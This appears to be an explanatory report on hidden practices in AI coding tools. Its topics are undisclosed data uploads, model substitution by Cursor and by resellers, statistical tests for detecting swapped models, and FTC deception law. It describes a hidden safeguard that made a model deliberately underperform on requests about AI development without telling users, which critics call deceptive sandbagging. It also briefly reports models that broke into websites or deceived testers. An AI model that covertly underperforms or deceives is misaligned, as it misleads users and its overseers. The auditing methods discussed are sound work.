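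This confirms that ZCode sent project data, the claim with the weakest outside evidence. But it doesn't explain much of what ferstar found. 林 and 郑 point out that ZCode prepared packages before each prompt and after each task, at times unrelated to writing a wiki. By then, ZCode's documentation said that Repo Wiki didn't read the Git folder, so it is unclear why that folder made up most of the package. And Z.ai's privacy policy mentioned only text, files and code that users submitted "through conversation", which doesn't describe a background copy of the whole project.

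Z.ai's changelog for version 3.12.2, dated 16 September, announced lower memory use for "repository snapshot upload", a line Z.ai deleted after the controversy began. 林 and 郑 argue that engineers don't tune the memory use of something that happens by accident, and this seems right. The line shows that Z.ai's developers knew about the uploads and were maintaining them as a normal feature, but not that they knew the settings failed to stop them. Three days later, the notes for version 3.14.0 described the same activity as an "abnormal upload" that Z.ai had now fixed (DoNews quotes the wording).

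Deleting the line was a poor decision, since it removed one of the few places where Z.ai had mentioned the uploads at all.

ferstar confirmed that version 3.14.0 no longer contained the upload system. Z.ai then published ZCode's code and brought in two outside organisations to check its storage. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found no data in the storage area that ZCode had used. NSFOCUS, a security company, confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area itself. But TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) notes that the full audit reports remain unpublished and that Z.ai has not disclosed whether anyone opened or decrypted the packages earlier. An inspection of an empty storage area can't establish what used to be in it, how long it was there or who copied it.

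Z.ai denies having trained on the data, and nobody outside the company can check this. 林 and 郑 note that a project's history is excellent material for training a coding model because it shows how programmers changed their code and why. They still think carelessness more likely explains the collection. A company that wanted training data would have had little reason to also collect hundreds of megabytes of cached files, and ZCode's packages look more like the work of engineers who reused a general-purpose packing routine without trimming it.

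## Testing which model answered and whether it changed

A proxy can capture every answer a coding tool receives, but the model that wrote the answer runs on a server outsiders can't inspect. When answers get worse, users often suspect that the company has changed the model. Four different events can give them that impression:

| Event | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed base model | The company built its model on someone else's and didn't say so | Cursor's Composer 2, March 2026 |
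| Substitution | A different model answers from the one the user chose | Resellers of GPT-5 and other models, late 2025 |
| Changed setting | The same model runs with less reasoning or different instructions | Claude Code's default effort, March 2026 |
| Fault | An error damages the model's answers | Anthropic's servers, August 2025 |

When a product's base model is undisclosed, the same model has answered from the start, so nothing has really changed. A user who learns that a setting was changed can often change it back. A fault can do as much damage as a deliberate downgrade, even though nobody decided to mislead customers.

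Outsiders can try to tell these events apart by looking for identifiers in the traffic, comparing many answers with a trusted reference, or repeating a fixed set of tasks.

### The model name in Cursor's traffic

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as "frontier-level coding intelligence" without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn discovered this within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a proxy, much as cereblab later did with Grok Build. One request contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work.

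Press accounts differ on who discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi technology. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users. VentureBeat's account is the most convincing because it includes the method and the exact identifier.

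Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base. Co-founder Aman Sanger said, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog", and promised to fix this for the next model. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company had access to Kimi through an authorised partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

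Cursor kept Sanger's promise by naming Kimi K2.5 as the base on its page for the next model, Composer 2.5. Rush had already named it on Cursor's website, in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The full *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued Kimi's initial training on a large dataset of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning.

The extra training is a fair reason to give the model a new name, but not to leave out its origin. Some customers have rules about Chinese software, and Cursor had reason to expect questions about where the model came from, because KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* had covered a similar discovery in late 2025. According to Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026), Cursor told two US House committees in November 2026 that it would explore phasing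 out Chinese open models "because of geopolitical risk".

An identifier is strong evidence when it contradicts the advertised name, because a company has little reason to plant a contradiction, but much weaker evidence when it matches, because the company or reseller can set it to anything. Fynn made the same point by suggesting that Cursor should "at least rename the model ID". The model's own answer when asked its name is weaker still, because it may repeat something from its training data or system prompt.

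When a safeguard reroutes a Fable 5 request to an Opus model, a label on the answer names the model that produced it, according to an Anthropic help page. The safeguards check all of the model's input, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything unusual. Without the label, a programmer could easily mistake the switch for a fault.

### Comparing answers with a reference

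Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a single strange answer is weak evidence that the model is different or has changed. A two-sample test compares two collections of answers and estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if both came from the same source.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a version for language models that works like this:

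1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts. Collect about 10 answers to each from the service under test, and the same number from a reference copy of the model with the same settings.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character.
3. Calculate the distance between the two collections.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, reject the idea that the two sources are the same.

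The distance in step 3, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the service − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 9. The distance before rescaling is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the two sources were identical, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

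Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered, for example by compressing them or adding a hidden watermark to their text. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test detected every swap to an unrelated model, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs of closely related Llama models.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the team could run its own reference copies. The test flagged 11 services as differing from the reference copies, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test. The output of one of them differed from the real Llama model's about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

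A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. Compression, a watermark, a badly implemented setting or a different model could each cause a failure. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. Liang co-founded that company, a conflict of interest that the paper declares. The team published its code and data, so others can check the result.

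The method would have been of little use for tracing Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5, the model it was built from. Cursor's extra training changed the model's answers, so a comparison of the two would probably have shown a difference.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret. To check a reseller of those models, a tester can use the official service as the reference. To check whether the official service has changed, the tester needs answers saved before the suspected change, so it makes sense to start collecting them before anything seems wrong. For a coding tool, the tester should keep the client version fixed, because a new system prompt can change the answers even if the model stays the same.

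### Why an honest service can fail

Later work found the two-sample test less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on compressed versions of smaller models and found that its detection rate never reached 20% and was usually close to 5%. The test rejects about 5% of honest services by chance, so in those cases it was nearly useless. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model at a reputable provider, apparently because they ran on different software.

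Honest providers also choose different settings, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) gives the examples of a default system prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A tester who compares the service with only one set-up could therefore accuse an honest provider of swapping the model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often this happens with its own method, using 80 samples per audit:

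| Difference from the reference | Audits that flagged a substitution |
|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 30% |
| Temperature of zero | 60% |
| Minimum instead of high reasoning effort, or the reverse | 61% |
| A different model | 78% |

The method can distinguish a new model from a small change in temperature, but the paper presents it as able to distinguish a new model from a new setting in general. Reasoning effort is a serious weakness. If a company lowered the default effort, more than half of these audits would wrongly report a different model. The method also estimates how much traffic the provider replaced, which separates the two cases better, at 14% for the effort change and 53% for a different model. That estimate is still far from exact, because the different model had replaced 100% of the traffic.

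A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* treats switching a small share of requests as the hardest case to detect, because it saves the provider money and leaves most answers unchanged. Its test runs the advertised model locally and calculates how likely that model would have been to write each answer. A few very unlikely answers could then stand out, whereas an average might hide them.

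*DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based uniformity test, which also relies on a local copy. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the service's answer using the local model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

Neither approach works for a tester who can't run the advertised model. Users of a finished coding product often also can't control the settings or see the full prompt. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the summaries of the model's reasoning that some products display. Codex users get such summaries, so this method could suit coding tools.

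### An audit of unofficial resellers

Programmers and researchers sometimes use unofficial resellers when they can't afford a model or its maker doesn't offer it where they live. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the German information security research centre CISPA, searched published research code for these services. They found 17, which 187 academic papers had used.

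Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 resellers in depth, between September and December 2025. They tried eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each one, for a total of 24 combinations. They did not test any Claude models.

The researchers mainly used fingerprinting. They sent each service a set of questions, compared its answers with those of known models and picked the closest match. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. In three more, it was the advertised model, but the match was unusually poor. The researchers also ran Gao and colleagues' two-sample test on several benchmarks. In 40 of 66 comparisons, the test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets of answers came from the same distribution.

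To measure the error rates, the team built three honest services and three that secretly used another model:

| Method | Honest services flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Two-sample test | 4.67% | 18.67% |

If all 24 services had been honest, a 3% error rate would have produced fewer than one false alarm on average. The resellers' answers therefore almost certainly differed from the official ones in many cases. But the error rates come from only three advertised models, and fingerprinting could be less accurate for others.

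It is also much harder to identify the model that answered. At two resellers, the service sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But both services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics exam, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B would probably have done far worse. Zhang and colleagues found that another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored just 3.33%. The services may have used another strong model, or GPT-5 with different settings.

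In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same family. One reseller's GPT-5 mini, for example, looked like the full GPT-5. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to do this, so careless routing or an error in the fingerprinting seems more likely.

The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-Reasoner. At two resellers, the model sold under that name matched DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without the long reasoning that customers had asked for. At one of them, it also scored 38.89 percentage points lower on AIME 2025 than the official service. Customers didn't get what they chose, though whether to call this a substitution or a changed setting depends partly on how those terms are defined.

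A service can also pass the identity check but give much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have reduced the model's reasoning to save money, and a limit on text length could be another cause. Testers should therefore measure answer quality as well as model identity.

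Claude Code lets users set a custom server address, so some complaints about Claude may concern a reseller's service. Before accusing Anthropic, a tester should try to reproduce the problem over a direct connection to Anthropic.

Developers, like resellers, could substitute another company's model for their own. In September 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, accused it of silently forwarding Kimi users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's, according to the Japanese site Timewell. The accusation remains unproven. China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear, and Moonshot had denied distillation in July.

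### Faults on Anthropic's servers

In August 2025 many users complained that Claude had become worse. Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints are often unfounded, but this time Anthropic confirmed a problem. It initially reported 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 after a botched update to its servers.

The full account was worse. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, the company described three overlapping faults:

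- From 5 August, it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations.
- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code.
- A change to how Claude picks its next word exposed a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely choice.

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16% for an hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Their later messages were then likely to go to the same type, so one programmer could get poor answers all day while a colleague noticed nothing. To outsiders, this would have looked much like a secret downgrade for selected customers.

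Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that denial, but the faults Anthropic described explain why users' reports contradicted each other.

### Changed defaults in Claude Code

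Complaints rose again in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had pointed to two changes. Since February, Claude had decided for itself how much reasoning a task needed. In March Anthropic had also lowered the default effort to medium. Later that month, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company attributed the complaints to three changes:

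| Change | Dates | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Changed setting |
| After an idle hour, Claude Code discarded earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once | 26 March to 10 April | Fault |
| A new instruction told Claude to keep its answers short | 16 to 20 April | Changed setting |

Anthropic had explained the lower default effort in a dialog inside Claude Code, and users could raise it again with a command. This was much better disclosure than a line in a changelog. But most users kept the new default, and many felt the model had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default after more complaints.

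All three changes were in Claude Code, and Anthropic said its API was unaffected. This makes them easier to investigate than the faults of 2025. The client sent the effort level, the command to discard reasoning and the new instruction, so a proxy could have recorded them. A tester could also have given the same tasks to Claude directly through the API. If the answers had got worse in Claude Code but not through the API, the client would have been the likely cause.

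Anthropic also wrote in the April post, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later, it released Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers. Anthropic may have meant only that it doesn't lower quality to save money, but the sentence has no such limit.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

To find out whether a tool has got worse, a tester can run a fixed set of coding tasks before and after the suspected change and count how many it completes. The main difficulty is chance. Suppose a tool used to pass 70% of tasks and now passes 60%. The tester wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The standard formula gives the number of tasks needed in each run:

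(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by luck, and the last bracket is the size of the drop.

So the tester needs about 353 tasks before the change and another 353 after it. With only 50 tasks in each run, the chance of detecting the same drop would be about 18%. A programmer who gets a dozen bad answers and feels that the tool has got worse may be right, but those answers are weak evidence.

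Detecting smaller drops takes far more tasks. Anthropic's original tests of its instruction to keep answers short showed no harm, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. If that meant a fall from 70% to 67%, the formula would require more than 3,700 tasks in each run.

Using the same tasks in both runs somewhat reduces the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are easy or hard for the tool every time. The tester should also fix that number in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look bad makes a false alarm more likely.

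### Changes that affect very few requests

Random testing is a poor way to find a change that affects only certain requests. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The chance that a random request avoids such a change is 0.9997, so the chance that *n* requests all avoid it is 0.9997 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of meeting the change at least once, this has to fall to 5%:

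*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9997) ≈ 10,000

Even after 10,000 requests, the tester would probably have only a few weakened answers and no way to tell them from ordinary poor ones. The average score would hardly change.

The same formula gives about 373 requests for the routing fault of August 2025, when it affected 0.8% of traffic. But the formula assumes that each request has an independent chance of being affected. Anthropic tended to keep a user on the same type of server, so a tester could easily have sent 373 requests from one account without encountering the fault. The tester would have needed many separate accounts.

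Testing takes far fewer requests if the tester knows which subject to target. If a safeguard affected 30% of requests about training language models, nine such requests would give a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. The tester could then compare the answers with answers to equally difficult requests on other subjects, but would need many more requests of both kinds to distinguish the effect from chance. Testers of Fable 5 would have known which subject to try because Anthropic had described the safeguard in the system card.

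## Deciding whether a gap is a broken promise

A tester can show that a product does something its maker hadn't told users about, but that alone doesn't establish how badly the company behaved. An undisclosed upload, for example, could reflect a lie, a badly worded setting or a bug. Critics are often quick to call it spying, while companies usually call it a mistake. Asking the same questions about every case makes it harder to settle on a label before looking at the evidence.

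### Six questions

1. What did the company tell users, and where? Copy out the exact words, the date and the likely reader. Far fewer customers read a system card than the label on a switch.
2. Does the behaviour contradict those words, or did the company only leave it out? A contradiction is easier to prove because it depends less on guesses about what users assumed.
3. Would knowing about the behaviour have changed a user's decision? Buying the tool is one decision, but so is opening a client's project with it or leaving passwords in the folder.
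4. Did the company design the behaviour, ship a default that nobody had reviewed, or make an error?
5. What evidence is there of what the company knew and intended?
6. If the company had a reason for secrecy, would it still have been able to disclose the practice in general terms?

A company can mislead people without meaning to, so its intentions don't determine whether it broke a promise. They matter more in judging how much blame it deserves and how far to trust its next statement.

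### The American test for deception

The questions about statements, contradictions and decisions closely follow a legal test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that it finds deception if three conditions hold:

- A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
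- It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

Two commissioners dissented, but a federal appeals court cited the test with approval (Fair, 2019), and the FTC later restated it (FTC, 2016). The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or actual harm.

If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as programmers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Programmers know that a cloud-based coding agent has to upload the files it reads, so a company is unlikely to deceive them by not spelling this out. But a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", so the standard isn't set by what the most expert users understand.

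If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This matters for the labels on settings, which are short and often ambiguous. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, although the FTC has accepted fine print for a qualification "of only limited relevance".

Omissions are the hardest to judge. The FTC wrote, "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." An omission is deceptive only if the company's words, or the way it sells the product, created a false impression that the missing fact would correct. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Native Alaskans had made them by hand.

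An omission that isn't deceptive can still be unlawful if it is unfair. The FTC gives the example of home insulation, where it made sellers disclose a measured figure because buyers had no standard way to compare products and couldn't reasonably avoid a bad choice. Users of a closed-source coding tool could make a similar argument, since most of them can't see what data it sends.

### Two promises that the FTC enforced

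In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of misleading users about security. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should let only the participants see or hear a call. According to the FTC's complaint, Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to meetings. The complaint also covered a small program that Zoom had secretly installed on Macs and that remained after users deleted the app. Zoom settled without paying a fine and agreed to run a security programme that outsiders would assess every two years.

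Twitter's 2022 case is closer to the disputes about settings. Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts. It used them for that, but also to target advertising, which the FTC treated as deceptive. Twitter paid $150 million, largely because it was already under an FTC order from 2011. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

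Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. Still, the Twitter case shows that a true statement about one use of data can mislead people about another use.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that an official confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, and that it also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the FTC opened the investigation that summer.

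On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it can use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each is more than 50 pages long. A source said the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

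Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC". She found no statement from Anthropic in the early coverage. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. It also expected to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny.

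As of early December 2026, the FTC had not publicly accused either company of deception in this investigation or said whether it would examine coding tools. The reports focus on incidents where models broke into websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and they don't mention Fable 5's hidden safeguard or Claude Code's marker. But the investigation could extend to such cases, because the FTC would need marketing materials and privacy policies to compare a company's statements with its products. None of the reports names xAI, Z.ai or Cursor's maker as a recipient.

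### Evidence of intent

An admission is usually the best evidence, especially if it damages the company. Anthropic's engineer called the marker an experiment, which confirmed that it was deliberate. When Cursor's co-founder called the missing Kimi credit "a miss", he admitted the omission and implied that nobody had planned it. The admission deserves more weight than the excuse, because the excuse did Cursor no harm.

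Obfuscation can show that a company meant to hide something. Anthropic scrambled the marker's lists of domains and keywords, which programmers don't do by accident. This doesn't show that Anthropic's purpose was bad, since it also had to hide the lists from resellers. ZCode's encryption is weaker evidence because companies routinely encrypt data before sending it. 林 and 郑 point out that Z.ai could read the encrypted package, but outsiders couldn't.

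Maintenance records, such as Z.ai's changelog entry about snapshot uploads, show what the developers knew. ferstar counted as many as 62 snapshot records during active use. That shows the feature ran routinely, but it would have done so whether the default was deliberate or careless.

A company's reaction to exposure is harder to interpret. Z.ai deleted the changelog entry, which looks bad, but it also apologised and offered compensation within hours. 林 and 郑 think a company planning long-term concealment would not have reacted so quickly. The speed is weak evidence, because any company caught in public has a reason to move fast.

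Motive is even weaker evidence, since nearly every AI company could use more data. But a lack of motive can help identify a fault. The server errors that Anthropic described in 2025, for example, damaged its own product and brought it no obvious benefit.

### The five cases compared

The judgements in the table are based on the FTC's test and don't predict what a court would decide. Chinese law would also apply to ZCode.

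| Case | What the company told users | Contradicted or left out? | Would it change a decision? | Designed, default or fault? | Reason for secrecy | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The launch post promised notices in three areas; the system card described the hidden safeguard | Left out of the post | Yes, for AI developers | Designed | Real, but harmless users bore the cost | Misleading post, though the policy was public |
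| Prompt marker | No known statement | Left out | Yes, for some users of custom servers | Designed and disguised | Good for the pattern, poor for the marker's existence | Undisclosed; deception doubtful |
| Grok Build | A switch read "Improve the model" | Contradicts one reasonable reading | Yes, for most users | Designed, for unexplained reasons | None known | Broken promise |
| ZCode | The privacy policy covered code submitted "through conversation" | Contradicted | Yes, for most users | Designed and on by default; the scope may have been careless | None known | Broken promise |
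| Composer 2 | The launch post didn't name the base model | Left out | Yes, for customers who avoid Chinese models | Unclear; Cursor called it "a miss" | None known | Undisclosed; deception depends on what customers assumed |

### The best defence of each company

Anthropic can say that it disclosed Fable 5's safeguard in the system card, which the launch post directed readers to. The people most affected were AI developers, who are unusually likely to read system cards. Anthropic could also argue that the safeguard mattered little to everyone else because it affected 0.03% of traffic.

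This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic concealed the policy, but a weaker defence of the launch post, in which Anthropic listed three areas and promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), which makes a case for Anthropic before criticising it, calls the omission "quite misleading". The essay also offers some evidence of materiality, since its author's friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard and were very reluctant to use Fable 5.

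The safeguard was also hard to reconcile with another public document, *Claude's constitution*, in which Anthropic describes how it wants its general-access models to behave. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic wants Claude to do its best or make clear where it isn't doing so, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming). Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the safeguard plausibly pushed Claude to do the opposite.

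Anthropic could fairly reply that the constitution is a goal for training the model and not a promise about every system around it. But users receive the same weakened answer whether the cause is the model or another part of the system. The safeguard conflicted with a published aim, which is less serious than breaking an explicit promise to customers.

Anthropic can argue that the marker was narrow and aimed at abuse. Thereallo calculated that his own computer, with its ordinary settings, would have sent an unmarked date, and he wrote that the aim of preventing resale "makes sense". No known statement by Anthropic ruled out such a marker, and most customers would probably have used Claude Code anyway if they had known about it. But Alibaba's ban shows that some organisations would have decided differently. A deception case would need evidence that users had a false belief about what the system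 prompt contained, and many had probably never thought about it.

xAI's best argument is that "Improve the model" accurately described a choice about training. Programmers also know that coding agents send code, and a separate configuration setting could block whole-project uploads. But programmers expect an agent to send the files it reads, not a file they have told it to leave alone. Many would also reasonably think that switching off "Improve the model" stopped xAI from collecting their code for its own purposes. A control in a configuration file is no better than fine print if users don't know to look for it. Of the five cases, this is the clearest broken promise. xAI's case would improve if it had prominently described the uploads somewhere that cereblab didn't check.

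The evidence is consistent with carelessness, and Z.ai can argue that Repo Wiki needed project data on its servers, that it deleted the data immediately and that the default was an error. But 林 and 郑 report that Z.ai's privacy policy also promised to notify users and obtain consent before a new feature collected information without a direct or reasonable connection to the original purpose. Z.ai might say that documenting a project is reasonably connected to coding. That argument is less persuasive because the packages contained far more than the wiki needed.

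Z.ai's marketing makes this worse. According to 林 and 郑, the company presented ZCode at launch as an alternative that freed users from remote control by the tool's maker. Yet Z.ai's server controlled when ZCode collected a project.

Cursor's maker can point out that it used Kimi with authorisation and put most of the computing power into its own training. It never claimed to have built Composer 2 from scratch, so its case resembles that of the Alaskan craft goods. Without a survey or similar evidence, nobody can be sure that customers assumed Cursor had trained the whole model.

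Another case in the FTC's statement supports the critics. The maker of the painkiller Anacin had tried to set its products apart from aspirin, so the FTC reasoned that buyers would care about the ingredients. Cursor gave its model a new name and presented it as its own, which suggests that it also thought the difference would matter to buyers. The FTC takes consumers' preferences as they are, so a customer wouldn't have to justify avoiding Chinese models. Cursor should have named Kimi, but the evidence of deception is weaker than for Grok Build or ZCode.

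A quick correction doesn't change whether the original statement was misleading, but it can reasonably affect the response. The FTC wrote that a money-back guarantee doesn't excuse deceptive advertising, though a seller who honours one may have a better chance of avoiding prosecution.

### Disagreements about secrecy

Readers who accept every entry in the table could still reasonably disagree about which company behaved worst. Claude Code's marker was the most clearly deliberate of the data-collection cases, but it carried the least data. Someone judging Anthropic's honesty might therefore consider the marker very serious, while someone choosing a tool for a client's code should worry more about whole-project uploads.

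The hardest disagreement is about secrecy that protects against abuse or distillation. Anthropic's argument that visible safeguards give attackers feedback has some technical support. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly changes a prompt based on whether a safeguard flags it.

It is less clear how long the secret would hold. One commenter on the essay argued that a Chinese developer would recognise the weakened answers within hours, so the secret would mainly deceive ordinary users. Another reasonably doubted this, because someone who has never seen Fable 5's full ability in AI research has nothing to compare the answers with. Neither commenter had tested their claim.

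Disclosure in general terms would have resolved much of the dispute over the marker, which by itself only identified a request. Anthropic did disclose Fable 5's safeguard in general terms, but critics still had good reason to object, because an innocent customer could get a worse answer without being told.

A better rule, suggested by how banks handle fraud, would let a company hide how it detects abuse, but not the fact that it has weakened the service for a particular user. Banks don't publish all the signs of fraud they look for, but a customer finds out when the bank declines a card. The constitution similarly lets Claude keep its reasons for declining private but requires it to be open about not helping. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) expected the same of any tool.

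Defenders of invisible safeguards can point out that even this notice helps an attacker. Anthropic now accepts that drawback, telling users in a statement that Willison reproduced, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". Others might still allow an invisible safeguard if a visible one would fail and the harm could be catastrophic.

Forethought worries more about the precedent than about the small share of traffic affected. A company could use the same methods to make a model less honest on a sensitive subject, or to target a political group or one person, and governments could press it to do so. Fable 5's safeguard was much narrower, and Anthropic published it. Anthropic should get some credit for publishing it, because companies will have less reason to document future practices if people judge documented ones as harshly as disguised ones.

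## What the law makes developers disclose

The ban on deception can punish a company for misleading users, but it seldom makes a company disclose information. Other laws do, and several of the newer ones apply specifically to AI developers. None was written with coding tools in mind. How much they help users of those tools depends on what each one makes a company publish, and whether a company that fully complied would have revealed the practices that outsiders found in 2026.

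### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it is the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

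Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased model weights and governs its own use of its models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A coding tool that uploads a client's repository could ruin a small business and still fall far below that threshold.

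The second public document is a transparency report, due whenever a company releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. It must include:

- the release date
- the languages and kinds of output that the model supports
- its intended uses
- any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use
- a way to contact the developer

Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and describe the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all the required information counts as the report.

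The item about restrictions is the most relevant to Fable 5's hidden safeguard, a policy of weakening answers about frontier LLM development. That policy looks like a generally applicable restriction, so Anthropic probably had to publish something about it. The law lets a company leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

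But Anthropic did describe the safeguard in its system card. It didn't include the same information in its launch post or notify each user who got a weakened answer, though SB 53 doesn't require either.

The report is about the model, so it doesn't cover Claude Code's marker or Grok Build's uploads, which were features of the client. It also doesn't cover the lower default effort in Claude Code, which left the model unchanged.

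Cursor's Composer 2 was probably too small for SB 53. A common way to estimate a model's training computation is to multiply six by the number of parameters it uses at a time and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trained on. For the Kimi K2.5 base, Moonshot's published figures are about 32 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

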